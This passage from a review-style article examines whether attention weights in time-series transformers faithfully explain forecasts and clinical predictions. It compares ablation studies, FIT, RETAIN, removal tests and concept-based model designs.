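| Weather | 0.162 | 0.154 | 0.152 | 0.152 |

Removing attention appears to improve the forecasts on most datasets, but the training settings may account for the improvement. Elsewhere in the same paper, PatchTST with ordinary attention has an error of 0.383 on ETTh1 and 0.153 on the weather data. These errors are about the same as those of the versions without attention in the table, so it's safer to call the result a tie.

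Zero attention did slightly worse on electricity and traffic data, but the average and the fixed table did not. These datasets have by far the most variables, with 321 electricity customers and 862 road sensors. That could matter for iTransformer, because its tokens are whole variables and zero attention stops it from combining information across them. Liang and colleagues write that iTransformer didn't need learned attention either. However, their detailed figures for it are identical to PatchTST's across five datasets and four forecast lengths, which is almost certainly a copying error.

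Two models can have equal errors but make different forecasts. If the true value is 10, forecasts of 9 and 11 have the same squared error. Jain and Wallace measured how far each prediction moved when the attention weights changed, whereas the figures here compare average errors. They show that learned weights don't make PatchTST more accurate, but individual forecasts may still change when the weights do.

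Liang and colleagues think the cause is how these models turn readings into vectors. PatchTST uses a linear layer to expand 16 readings into 128 numbers, and freezing this layer at its random starting values left the error on electricity data at 0.130. They argue that such vectors contain little information that attention can use, and a later section describes the artificial series they built to examine this. But learned attention weights still made little difference with more elaborate embeddings. When PatchTST used a small neural network as the embedding, its error on the weather data was 0.154 with learned weights and 0.155 with averaged ones. Liang and colleagues concede that there must be a deeper cause, perhaps that a patch of 16 readings contains so little information.

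### Changing the weights after training

A heatmap describes a finished model, so Liang and colleagues also disturbed the weights of a model that had already learned to use them. The disturbed weights were

A = (1 − α) · softmax(scores + noise) + α/T

Raising α from 0 to 1 moves the weights towards a plain average, and stronger noise makes them more random. The forecasting error hardly changed, even when the disturbance completely erased the learned weights. Disturbing the feed-forward network in a similar way made the forecasts much worse.

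Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, got a seemingly opposite result. They set the whole output of every attention layer to zero in trained PatchTST models, and also trained new models with that output fixed at zero. The last two columns of the table show how much the error changed.

| Dataset | Error with attention | Attention removed after training | Trained without attention |
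|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | +1.6% | +0.4% |
| ETTh2 | 0.275 | +0.3% | +0.5% |
| ETTm1 | 0.289 | +17.6% | +2.0% |
| ETTm2 | 0.164 | +11.4% | +0.6% |
| Weather | 0.151 | +34.8% | +4.3% |
| Electricity | 0.130 | +22.5% | +3.1% |
| Exchange rates | 0.092 | +11.4% | −2.6% |
| Traffic | 0.367 | +26.3% | +5.4% |

When Kim and Kim removed attention from a trained model, the error rose by 14.4% on average across the datasets. When they trained without attention, it rose by only 2.0%. The models trained with attention relied on it, although the tasks hardly needed it.

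The two studies are compatible if PatchTST depends on the attention layer's output but not on its particular weights. Suppose three patches have values of 2, 4 and 6 and learned weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which give an output of 3.8. Equal weights give 4, which later layers can probably handle. Setting the output to zero gives those layers a value far from any they received in training. Kim and Kim acknowledge that this unfamiliar input may account for some of the damage. Serrano and Smith had tried to avoid this problem by rescaling the remaining weights.

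Averaging the weights is the more relevant test for a heatmap, because a heatmap shows how the weights differ from one another. By that test, PatchTST's heatmaps explain very little. Averaging the weights in Kim and Kim's trained models would show whether this holds for the weather and traffic data, where removing attention reduced performance the most.

Kim and Kim's results for iTransformer give less support to Liang and colleagues' conclusion. Removing attention from trained models raised the error by 18.5% on average, compared with 14.0% for removing the feed-forward networks. The increase was 38% on electricity data and 62% on traffic data, while the error on exchange rates fell slightly. Attention therefore seems to matter more when the tokens are variables and there are hundreds of them. Even then, the weights may not have to adapt to each input. *OLinear* (2025) reports that transformer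 forecasters consistently performed better when a linear module for relating variables replaced self-attention.

### Longer patches and missing positions

Liang and colleagues also lengthened PatchTST's non-overlapping patches until a single patch covered the entire input, and the error barely changed. A softmax over one token always gives it a weight of 1, so the attention weight cannot vary and a heatmap would have only one cell.

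Kim and Kim instead shrank each token to a single reading. They used linear probes to measure how much each part of the first layer helped make properties such as volatility readable. With patches of 16 readings, the feed-forward network raised the probes' accuracy by 20.4 percentage points on average and attention raised it by 6.4. With single readings, the feed-forward network added 2.3 points and attention added 10.9. This makes sense because one reading has no volatility, and only attention can combine readings at that stage. Yet on the four datasets they tested, removing the feed-forward networks from these single-reading models still did more damage than removing attention. As with Toto, probe results are a poor guide to what the forecast depends on.

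In another experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted the positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each token belongs, from a trained PatchTST and a trained vision transformer. The vision transformer cuts an image into patches and sorts the image into one of ten classes. Its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 32.4%, while PatchTST's error stayed at 0.142.

PatchTST can still use the order of its patches without any markers, because its final layer has separate weights for each patch position. With an input of 336 readings, PatchTST has 42 overlapping patches, each represented by 128 numbers, so a 96-step forecast takes 42 × 128 × 96 = 516,096 weights in that layer. Most of what the model has learned about timing could be in these weights, which an attention heatmap doesn't show.

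The vision transformer also shows that the replacement test can detect a model that depends on its learned attention weights. When Liang and colleagues averaged the weights in all eight of its layers, its accuracy fell to 33.4%. Averaging only the first four layers left it at 82.1%, and averaging only the last four cut it to 44.2%. Adding more layers to PatchTST in the hope of a similar effect brought little improvement.

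### Models pretrained on many series

Foundation models for time series learn from large datasets and can forecast series they weren't trained on. Liang and colleagues say that replacing attention in these models gave results consistent with the rest, but their figures are more mixed.

The foundation model Timer relies on its tokens exchanging information. On electricity data, its error was 0.133 with learned weights, 0.135 with averaged weights and 0.154 with zero attention. On traffic data, the errors were 0.350, 0.358 and 0.394. These results fit the explanation suggested above for PatchTST, that the model depends on mixing its tokens but much less on the learned weights.

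Learned weights appear to help another model, Lag-Llama, on some data and hurt it on others, with no clear pattern. Its forecasts are probability distributions, and a lower score is better. On hospital data, every replacement for the learned weights improved the score, and the identity matrix lowered it from 0.120 to 0.065. On exchange rates, the identity matrix raised the score from 0.015 to 0.115. Averaging raised it only to 0.019, but made forecasts of solar power considerably worse (0.489 instead of 0.381).

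*The Few Govern the Many* (2025) examines twelve large forecasting models and finds that attention is spread almost equally in every layer. The models still performed well after the researchers removed most of the layers and fine-tuned the rest. This is good evidence of redundancy between layers, but weaker evidence about the attention weights in the remaining layers, where a few tokens still strongly influenced the forecast.

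### Attention to the frames of a video

Rizzo, Conati and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Saliency-based Explanations for Deep Learning Models*, adapted two of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests to video. Their models estimate the colour of the light in the last frame of a short clip, so that a camera can correct for it. They used 600 phone videos of 3 to 17 frames each. A convolutional network processes each frame, and an LSTM combines the outputs.

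Rizzo and colleagues compared nine models. The weights could apply to regions of a frame (spatial), to whole frames (temporal), or to both. These weights came from attention, from a confidence map, or from both, with confidence used for regions and attention for frames. A separate module computes attention, whereas the confidence map is an extra output of the network that already processes the frame. The researchers averaged each frame's confidence map to get a weight for the whole frame.

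They trained and tested every model on four splits of the data and used statistical tests to compare the errors, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter had relied on a single split. In the first test, they put random weights into each trained model. All nine models became significantly worse, so all nine passed.

For the second test, they replaced the layers that combine information across regions or frames with linear ones, then gave the simplified model weights from the full model. Passing required these imported weights to work better than the simplified model's own, and the simplified model to beat the full model with random weights. The table gives the average error in degrees.

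| Weights | Full model, learned | Full model, random | Simplified model, own | Simplified model, imported | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, spatial | 2.32 | 2.74 | 9.70 | 4.10 | Fail |
| Attention, temporal | 2.22 | 2.90 | 9.64 | 9.65 | Fail |
| Attention, both | 2.83 | 3.66 | 9.64 | 7.12 | Fail |
| Confidence, spatial | 2.64 | 10.43 | 9.69 | 3.86 | Pass |
| Confidence, temporal | 2.28 | 2.94 | 9.65 | 9.65 | Fail |
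| Confidence, both | 2.90 | 12.16 | 9.64 | 5.03 | Pass |
| Combination, spatial | 2.45 | 11.70 | 9.69 | 3.64 | Pass |
| Combination, temporal | 2.60 | 5.23 | 9.64 | 9.66 | Fail |
| Combination, both | 2.84 | 9.97 | 9.64 | 8.35 | Fail |

Every model that used only attention and every model whose weights applied only to frames failed the second test. Rizzo and colleagues suspect that frame weights concentrate on too few frames, so a model learns not to depend on them. They also checked that the imported weights differed a good deal from the simplified model's own, so similar weights can't explain why the swap changed nothing.

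Spatial attention and spatial confidence differ less than the pass/fail verdicts suggest. Imported spatial attention lowered the simplified model's error from 9.70 to 4.10 degrees, almost as much as spatial confidence did. Attention failed the test only because the full model performed well even with random attention weights, which set the error to beat at 2.74 degrees, compared with 10.43 for spatial confidence. The attention model probably did depend less on its weights than the confidence model did, but those weights seem to have been nearly as informative.

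The temporal failures are also hard to interpret. Without its LSTM, the simplified model had an error of about 9.65 degrees whichever frame weights it received. It may have been too weak for any weights to help.

The first test was easier to pass than Wiegreffe and Pinter's original because it involved no retraining. Rizzo and colleagues came closer to the original when they trained a model with neither attention nor confidence. Its error was 2.28 degrees, and none of the nine models differed significantly from it. Estimating the colour of light doesn't seem to require attention, although scrambling a trained model's attention weights makes it less accurate. These results come from one task and one dataset, a limit that Rizzo and colleagues acknowledge.

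### Would a harder task need attention?

Defenders of attention can reply that these tasks are too simple to need it. Many series roughly follow an autoregressive rule, such as

x(t) = 0.6 x(t − 1) + 0.3 x(t − 2) + noise

The best weights on past values are then always 0.6 and 0.3. A model that computes new weights for each input can't improve on them, and may do worse by fitting the noise. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) studies such processes and identifies limits on what transformers can represent compared with classical linear forecasters.

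Other forecasts need weights that depend on the input. Suppose a patient takes several doses of insulin a day at irregular times, and the forecast depends on the glucose reading at the most recent dose. That reading may be two hours old in one record and nine hours old in another. Attention can pick out the right reading in each record, but a fixed table of weights can't, because it weights readings only by their age.

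There is good evidence that the standard benchmarks are mostly of the first kind. In *A Closer Look at Transformers for Time Series Forecasting*, Chen, Céspedes and Barnaghi (2025) found that performance on these benchmarks comes mainly from each variable's own past. They attribute this largely to the datasets, which are stationary and whose variables depend mostly on their own history. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) found that a narrow, one-layer version of PatchTST was broadly as accurate as the published model on eight benchmarks, and suggests that forecasting these datasets may not require what transformers do best. Zeng and colleagues had limited their conclusion to existing benchmarks.

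Models with attention can do better on other data. Garcia and Remy (2026) generated artificial series with known dependencies across time and between variables in *Statistical benchmarking of transformer models in low signal-to-noise time-series forecasting*. Transformers that alternate between attention across time and attention between variables could outperform linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, boosting methods and ordinary neural networks. This comparison doesn't show how much the learned attention weights contribute, because the models differ in other ways too.

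Lim and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the Temporal Fusion Transformer's attention weights with a fixed table, which made its forecasts worse. Their data included grocery sales with promotions and holidays, whose dates change, so a fixed table can't account for them. This result is hard to reconcile with any claim that forecasting models in general can do without learned attention.

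So the reply answers that general claim, and Liang and colleagues don't claim that transformers are inherently unsuited to forecasting. But the reply is a much weaker defense of heatmaps from the benchmark tasks. If electricity use is too regular to need attention, a heatmap from an electricity forecaster probably explains little, even if its peaks match the daily cycle well.

GATSM needed attention for heartbeat recordings but not for predicting hospital mortality or sepsis, so attention isn't always necessary on medical data. Someone who wants to show a doctor an attention heatmap can check whether the trained model depends on its attention weights by averaging them and measuring how much each prediction changes.

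## Do attention weights pick out the time steps that matter?

A model can depend on its attention weights even if the largest weights don't fall on the most important time steps. Researchers test whether the weights pick out the important steps in two ways. They can build artificial series in which they know which reading decides the outcome, then check whether an explanation method ranks that reading first. Or they can remove the readings that a method ranks highest from real series and measure how much the predictions worsen.

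Both tests have a weakness. An artificial series has a known right answer, but a trained model may have learned to use something else. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorMoE*, point out that if a model relies on background noise, a faithful explanation will highlight the noise. That explanation would fail a test against known answers even though it is accurate. Removal tests measure the model's own behaviour, but their results depend on what researchers put in place of the removed data.

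Attention usually does badly in published comparisons of both kinds. However, the most detailed one used attention weights from one model to explain a different model, and most other methods it tested also did badly on the harder series.

### Three kinds of artificial series

*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) compared RETAIN, the attention model for health records, with seven other methods. The model to be explained was a recurrent network that makes a new prediction at every time step.

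In the spike data, three variables fluctuate around a trend and occasionally spike. The label switches from 0 to 1 when one particular variable first spikes, so a correct explanation should pick out that variable at that moment. Spikes in the other two variables don't affect the label. The recurrent network learned this rule almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.99.

The state data come from a system that switches at random between two hidden states. Its three variables follow a different distribution in each state, and the chance of switching changes over time. The label is yes or no, drawn at random with a probability that depends only on variable 1 in the first state and only on variable 2 in the second. Tonekaboni and colleagues count an observation as important only if it belongs to the relevant variable and occurs when the state changes.

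The switch-feature data follow the same idea, but Gaussian processes generate the readings, so each reading is related to the ones around it.

Tonekaboni and colleagues' own method, FIT, looks for readings that account for a change in the prediction. Its score for a reading x at time t is

I(x, t) = KL(p(y | X₀:ₜ) ∥ p(y | X₀:ₜ₋₁)) − KL(p(y | X₀:ₜ) ∥ p(y | X₀:ₜ₋₁, x))

where X₀:ₜ stands for all readings up to time t, and KL is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here between two predictions. The first term measures how far the prediction moved when all the new readings arrived. The second measures how much of that movement is still unexplained if only x arrives. To get a prediction from x alone, FIT fills in the other new readings with likely values from a separate generative model.

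Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when a new set of readings arrives. The first term is 0.38. If the heart rate alone would have raised the risk to 0.5, the second term is 0.02 and the heart rate's score is 0.36. If the potassium level alone would have left the risk at 0.2, its score is 0.

### How the methods scored

The first three columns of the table give each ranking's AUROC against the known answers, which is the chance that a decisive observation ranks above an irrelevant one. The last three columns show how much the recurrent network's own AUROC fell when Tonekaboni and colleagues removed the observations that each method ranked highest.

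| Method | Spike | State | Switch | Drop, spike | Drop, state | Drop, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.968 | 0.798 | 0.720 | 0.323 | 0.710 | 0.460 |
| Occlusion with random values | 0.943 | 0.538 | 0.509 | 0.231 | 0.264 | 0.058 |
| Occlusion with values from the data | 0.942 | 0.554 | 0.590 | 0.344 | 0.504 | 0.200 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.941 | 0.550 | 0.523 | 0.356 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.933 | 0.486 | 0.506 | 0.295 | 0.252 | 0.143 |
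| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.565 | 0.545 | 0.375 | 0.043 | 0.127 |
| LIME | 0.926 | 0.482 | 0.529 | 0.003 | −0.040 | 0.071 |
| RETAIN | 0.249 | 0.510 | 0.521 | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.010 |

Occlusion is a form of leave-one-out that replaces the omitted input with another value. DeepLIFT and gradient SHAP, like integrated gradients, trace the prediction back through the network. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input.

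On the spike data, RETAIN scored 0.249, far worse than every other method and well below the 0.5 of a random ranking. This suggests that something systematic pushed the decisive spikes down its list. One possible cause is that RETAIN's contributions can be negative, so a ranking that kept the signs would put a spike with a large negative contribution last. The score also varied widely, with a reported spread of ±0.168.

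But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful heatmap. In a series with three variables and 100 time steps, a method that ranks the decisive spike 23rd out of 300 observations has an AUROC of about 0.93, even though the 22 darkest cells in its heatmap are all wrong. The area under the precision-recall curve is a stricter measure because it is high only when the decisive observation ranks at or near the top. On the spike data, LIME scored only 0.010 on that measure, compared with 0.866 for FIT and 0.932 for occlusion with values from the data.

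On the state data, RETAIN's 0.510 is close to chance, but the six methods other than FIT scored only between 0.482 and 0.565. By the stricter measure, RETAIN (0.031) scored slightly higher than LIME, gradient SHAP and both kinds of occlusion (0.023 to 0.027). Removing RETAIN's top observations also did about as much damage as removing those of DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. Attention did poorly on these tests, but the results give no reason to replace it with gradient-based methods.

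### RETAIN was explaining a different model

In Jain and Wallace's experiments, the attention weights came from the same network as the predictions, but here they come from a different one. RETAIN is a complete network itself, so researchers can't apply it to a network they have already trained. Tonekaboni and colleagues' published code, *time series explainability*, requires a trained black-box network and offers RETAIN as one of several explainers.

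The removal test is therefore unfair to RETAIN. Suppose creatinine and urea both rise when a patient's kidneys fail, and RETAIN could predict as well from creatinine as the recurrent network does from urea. Removing creatinine would hardly affect the recurrent network, so RETAIN's attention weights would look like a bad explanation even though they correctly showed which reading RETAIN used. A fair test would remove the readings from RETAIN's input and measure how much RETAIN's own predictions worsen.

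The artificial series reduce this problem, because any model that learned the spike rule has to use the same spikes. But the results tables give the recurrent network's accuracy and not RETAIN's. If RETAIN never learned the rule, its scores could accurately reflect how a bad model makes its predictions.

In the table of spike results in *What went wrong and when?*, RETAIN's name carries a marker for a footnote that might have settled the matter. The footnote is missing from the published paper, even though two reviewers pointed out the omission before publication. The 0.249 is a result for one version of RETAIN on one simple task, so it doesn't measure how faithful attention is in general.

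### What counts as the right answer

The definition of importance in the state data also favours FIT. The label depends on variable 1 while the system is in the first state, so a model needs that variable at every step, but only the reading at the change of state counts as correct. *Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023), a paper on a software library for explaining time series models, describes a similar dataset by other researchers in which one variable determines the label at each time step, so the relevant variable is important throughout each state. A method that highlights that variable throughout a state would be right on that dataset but mostly wrong on Tonekaboni and colleagues'.

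Tonekaboni and colleagues say that attention and gradient methods can find the right variable in each state but keep highlighting it after the change. This can't fully explain why the methods' AUROC scores are near 0.5. With three variables, 100 time steps and one change of state halfway, a method could give the relevant variable the same high score at every step and everything else zero. It would highlight 100 of the 300 observations, including the decisive one, and its AUROC would be about 0.83, slightly better than FIT's 0.798. Scores near 0.5 therefore mean that the methods weren't consistently finding the right variable either.

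FIT's definition of importance can also overlook observations whose effect comes later. One reviewer of *What went wrong and when?* imagined a model whose prediction changes only if a variable equals 1 at two steps in a row. FIT gives all the credit to the second step, because the prediction didn't change when the first reading arrived. The reviewer noted that RETAIN and integrated gradients don't have this shortcoming, and that it matters in medicine, where a drug may have little effect at first and a large one later. Tonekaboni and colleagues replied in the final version that they could extend FIT to delayed effects.

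### Removing readings from hospital records

Real patient records don't come with a known answer about which observations matter, so Tonekaboni and colleagues tested explanations by removing observations. They used MIMIC-III, a database of about 40,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. One recurrent network predicted death within the next 48 hours from 8 vital signs, 20 laboratory measurements and basic facts such as age. A second network predicted treatments such as ventilation.

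One test removed the 5% of observations with the highest scores. The other removed the top 50 observations from each record and included only patients whose predicted risk or need for treatment changed a lot during their stay. The table gives the drop in the network's AUROC.

| Method | Death, top 5% | Death, top 50 | Treatment, top 5% | Treatment, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.046 | 0.133 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
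| Occlusion with random values | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.022 | 0.058 |
| Occlusion with values from the data | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.024 | 0.066 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.036 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| LIME | 0.028 | 0.087 | 0.028 | 0.064 |
| RETAIN | 0.020 | 0.032 | – | – |

RETAIN has no results for the treatment task because Tonekaboni and colleagues couldn't reproduce it for a network that predicts several labels at once. On the mortality task it came last in both tests, but its reported spread of 0.014 on the first test is large enough to cover several other methods' scores. The table has no random ranking, so we can't tell whether RETAIN's choices were better than chance. As before, the readings also came from a different model.

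FIT's large lead in the second mortality test is probably partly due to the choice of patients. FIT picks out readings that change the prediction, and the test used the patients whose predictions changed the most. On the treatment task, removing the top 50 observations hurt performance more for five of the other six methods than for FIT.

### Why removal is harder in a time series

Neighbouring readings often carry the same information. If a patient's heart rate stays at 120 for six hours, a model can rely heavily on that heart rate, yet removing the fourth hour's reading will change nothing. Someone who used this removal to test a heatmap highlighting the fourth hour would wrongly conclude that the model ignores that reading. Serrano and Smith met the same problem with repetitive texts and removed items one after another until the decision changed. In a densely sampled series, that can take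 very many removals.

Researchers who remove a reading also have to replace it with something, and different choices can give opposite results. Suppose an exchange rate has climbed from 1.00 to 1.50 and the latest reading is the most important one. Tonekaboni and colleagues would replace it with the previous value, say 1.49, and the forecast would barely move, so the reading would look irrelevant. If they used the average over the whole dataset, say 1.20, the input would show a sudden crash and the forecast might change completely, which would make the reading look crucial.

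Carrying the previous value forward removes only the change at that step, so it suits FIT, which looks for changes, better than a method that highlights steady but important readings.

Filling a gap can mislead the model as well as deprive it of information. When Tonekaboni and colleagues removed FIT's top observations from the state data, the network's AUROC fell by 0.71. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so at most 0.29 was left, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The network's predictions must have been systematically wrong, probably because the filled-in values made the system look as though it were still in its previous state. Part of the drop therefore reflects these errors rather than the loss of the removed readings.

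Enguehard's library offers several ways to keep the altered series realistic. Users can draw the filler from real data, add noise and average over repeated runs, or give less weight to altered series that look unlike anything in the dataset. The library can also run the test in reverse by keeping only the top-ranked readings and checking how far the prediction moves. Users still can't determine from these options which filler is right, so a result that holds for several fillers is more convincing than a result for one.

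### Attention in a forecasting model

A newer comparison, *NVExplain*, reports results for attention in MOMENT, a large pretrained forecaster. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) asked which of the last 128 readings mattered for forecasts up to 72 steps ahead, then replaced the top-ranked readings with the dataset average. A forecast step passed if it changed by more than a minimum amount, and by clearly more than when they replaced random or bottom-ranked readings. The table gives the percentage of steps that passed.

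| Method | Weather | Influenza-like illness | Exchange rates | Electricity transformer (ETTh1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 7.4 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 13.9 |
| Attention weights | 54.2 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 21.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 48.5 | 76.1 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| TimeSHAP | 64.8 | 44.4 | 67.6 | 99.1 |
| Semantic flow (Li and colleagues) | 96.3 | 67.1 | 88.9 | 99.1 |

Attention did worse than a random ranking on exchange rates and illness, and only a little better on the transformer data. On the weather data it beat integrated gradients, and replacing its top-ranked readings changed the forecasts more on average (0.092) than replacing those of integrated gradients (0.067) or TimeSHAP (0.071), a version of SHAP for sequences. It also took about a tenth of a second to compute, while integrated gradients took more than four minutes. Li and colleagues describe the attention scores only as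 normalised weights. They don't specify the layers or heads, and a different choice might have changed the results.

The good result on weather is weaker than it looks, because replacing the readings with the smallest attention weights changed the forecasts slightly more than replacing those with the largest. The gap was wider on the transformer data, where the average change was 0.316 for the bottom-ranked readings, 0.229 for the top-ranked and 0.115 for random ones.

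Both ends of the ranking matter more than a random selection, which seems odd. A likely reason is that attention weights vary smoothly over time, so the top and bottom of the ranking are unbroken stretches of readings. Random removal leaves neighbouring readings that carry nearly the same information, but removing a whole stretch takes those out too. If so, attention beats the random ranking on weather partly because the readings removed come in blocks, and removing a randomly placed block would be a fairer comparison.

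The strong results for semantic flow raise a different doubt, because its formula always ranks the readings by age, whatever the input. Semantic flow measures how far MOMENT's internal representation moves each time the input window advances by one step. A reading's score is a running total of these movements, each multiplied by a positive factor, so the total can't decrease. Li and colleagues' example map ranks the most recent readings highest. Their method would then pass the test by always selecting the latest readings, which a person could do without looking at the model.

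For these forecasts, the rule "the latest readings matter most" is a better guess at which time steps matter than the attention weights are. Anyone who tests an attention heatmap from a forecasting model should include this rule among the baselines.

### Heatmaps in intensive care

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) compares 14 methods by looking at their heatmaps. The model being explained predicts whether a patient's circulation will fail within the next 12 hours. It makes a new prediction every five minutes from 231 measurements, so the heatmap for a week's stay has 2,016 time steps and 465,696 cells. A reading can matter for one prediction and not for a later one, so many methods produce a separate heatmap of this size for every prediction.

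RETAIN's scores changed smoothly over time, which Yadav and Subbian thought suited the data. But the scores covered a narrow range, which made it hard to tell important readings from unimportant ones, and they rose mainly after the circulation had failed. A doctor would learn little from them about which readings led the model to predict a failure. Yadav and Subbian add that Choi and colleagues designed RETAIN for separate hospital visits, not for continuous monitoring.

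Other methods also had problems. Gradient and SHAP heatmaps put nearly all the importance on the current step and looked very different for two predictions five minutes apart. Removing single readings gave maps that looked like noise. FIT's scores jumped from one step to the next. Yadav and Subbian preferred DynaMask and ExtremalMask, which learn which parts of the input they can blur or replace without changing the prediction. With these two methods, importance rose before the failure.

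This study is better evidence of which heatmaps look plausible than of which are faithful. It covers only two patients and includes no removal test or data with known answers. A patient's condition rarely changes much in five minutes, but the inputs behind a model's prediction can, for example when a laboratory result arrives. DynaMask's training also rewards smooth masks, so their smoothness isn't evidence about the model. The model was a transformer, but the study didn't evaluate its attention weights. Among the 14 methods, only RETAIN provided attention scores.

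### Better results for attention, and worse ones for its rivals

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023), in *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, used a transformer's attention weights to simplify time series with a single variable. The simplified series were much less complex, but classification performance stayed similar, so the simplification must have preserved much of what the task needed. Schwenke and Atzmueller don't treat the weights as direct measures of importance, because a transformer has many tables of weights and there is no agreed way to combine them.

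Such results need to be compared with chance, because a time series can remain recognisable after much of it is removed. Xie and colleagues tested rankings by keeping only the highest-ranked part of each series and retraining a classifier on it. On recordings of handwritten characters, a random ranking scored 0.771 and the best method scored 0.939. On heartbeat recordings, the random ranking scored 0.693, higher than plain gradients (0.649) and integrated gradients (0.675).

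Xie and colleagues also built four artificial datasets with known answers. Their results show how unreliable the alternatives to attention can be, though they didn't test attention itself. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve.

| Dataset | Random ranking | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients | FIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short decisive pattern | 0.199 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.353 |
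| A combination of patterns | 0.389 | 0.317 | 0.458 | 0.510 |
| One distracting pattern | 0.392 | 0.512 | 0.734 | 0.578 |
| Several distracting patterns | 0.396 | 0.492 | 0.657 | 0.589 |

Plain gradients did worse than chance on the first two datasets. FIT did better than integrated gradients on those two, but integrated gradients did clearly better when the series contained distracting patterns. Anyone who replaces attention with another method still needs to test that method on data similar to their own.

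## Can a temporal model's internal variables be made to match experts' concepts?

The easiest way to check whether a model has learned a concept is to train it on data built around one. Liang and colleagues made an artificial series from a sine wave, some noise and a triangular bump every 80 steps. Each bump is an event whose height depends on a hidden state, and each state depends only on the previous one. State 0 changes to state 1 at random times, but the states after that follow a fixed rule. A person who knew the rule could forecast the next event just by finding the latest one.

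They trained PatchTST on windows of 336 readings, which it splits into 21 patches. Four or five of the patches contain an event. In all three attention layers, event patches and other patches had almost the same distribution of weights. PatchTST also failed to learn the rule. Across 51,200 samples, it occasionally got state 2 wrong, although that state was certain to occur, and it did worse on state 3. The bump for state 3 should have been 2 high, but the forecasts often leaned towards 1.

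In one plotted example, the latest event has almost no attention weight, and PatchTST forecasts a height of 1 instead of 2. The plot's labels suggest that the latest event was in a state with zero height. If so, its patch looked like any patch without an event, and the model could have located the event only by counting 80 steps from an earlier bump.

The low weights may even be faithful. We wouldn't expect a model that hasn't learned the rule to give particular events high weights, so an engineer who knew the rule could have seen from the heatmap that something was wrong.

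### Why the model missed the events

Liang and colleagues blame the linear embedding that turns each patch into a vector. In a language model, the same kind of layer works as a lookup table, so every word gets its own vector, which training can place anywhere. With a patch of readings, a linear layer can only rescale and mix the numbers. If E is the embedding, s the sine wave, b a bump of height 1 and a the height of the event, then

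E(s + a·b) = E(s) + a·E(b)

A bump twice as high moves the vector twice as far in the same direction, and an event of height zero doesn't move it at all. The embedding therefore can't give each state its own vector. The feed-forward networks in later layers are nonlinear, so they could still have built a variable for events, but apparently didn't in this experiment.

The expansion of inputs by a linear embedding can't alone explain why attention fails in time series. Vision transformers also start with a linear embedding, and Liang and colleagues suggest that they still rely heavily on attention because image patches contain more data. A standard vision transformer turns 768 numbers into 768, whereas iTransformer expands 96 readings into 512 numbers, 5.3 times as many. But the vision transformer in their own experiments expanded patches of 48 numbers (4 by 4 pixels in three colours) into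 256, which is also 5.3 times as many.

This one artificial series shows that PatchTST can fail to learn a simple rule when the data contain little else to learn. It doesn't show how often this happens with real data, or that the embedding causes the failure. Testing the embedding's role would require training the same model on the same series with a different embedding and checking whether it learned the rule. On weather data, changing the embedding didn't make learned attention weights more useful.

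If training on forecasts alone doesn't produce a concept, designers can build it into the model or search a trained model for something that resembles it. With either approach, the model's hidden states may contain a concept that its forecasts don't depend on, as with burstiness in Toto, and a variable that does affect the forecasts may mean nothing to an expert.

### Building the concepts in

De Felice and colleagues propose a design in which every prediction passes through the expert's concepts. An encoder computes concepts from the readings, a propagation step carries them forward in time, and a decoder makes the prediction. The table shows their version for the engineer who monitors a machine.

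| Variable | How the model computes it |
|---|---|
| Overheating now | 1 if the latest reading is above the threshold, otherwise 0 |
| Thermal stress now | A convolutional network applied to all readings so far |
| Thermal stress at the next step | g(thermal stress now) |
| Degradation at the next step | f(thermal stress now) |
| Failure at the next step | A linear function of overheating now and of stress and degradation at the next step |

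Training would minimise a loss with three parts:

L = α·L_task + β·L_concept + γ·L_prop

The first part, the task loss, penalises wrong predictions of failure. The second, the concept loss, compares the current concepts with their labels, and the third, the propagation loss, does the same for the concepts at the next step. Suppose thermal stress is 40 now and will be 50 at the next step. A model that predicts failure correctly while its stress variable reads 70 now has a small task loss but a large concept loss. If the variable reads 40 now and 65 at the next step, the propagation loss penalises the error. De Felice and colleagues include the propagation loss to stop the concepts from drifting over time.

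An engineer could also correct such a model, which an attention heatmap doesn't let her do. If she knows that the stress is 40 but the model estimates 60, she can change the value, and every later estimate of stress, degradation and failure changes with it.

The example has two problems, however. De Felice and colleagues suggest making g a non-decreasing function because heat damage is irreversible. But g(s) = 0.5s is also non-decreasing, and it would cut the stress from 40 to 20 in a single step. To rule that out, g(s) must never be less than s. The function g also uses only the current stress. A machine that has run at 90 degrees for four steps and one that reached 120 and then cooled to 80 both have a stress of 40, so g forecasts the same future stress for both, although only the first is still overheating. Adding overheating as an input to g would help, and the general design allows it.

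De Felice and colleagues have not tested this design. If it worked, it would be strong evidence on every point, because the labels come from the expert and the decoder has no other source of information.

### A forecaster trained towards two concepts

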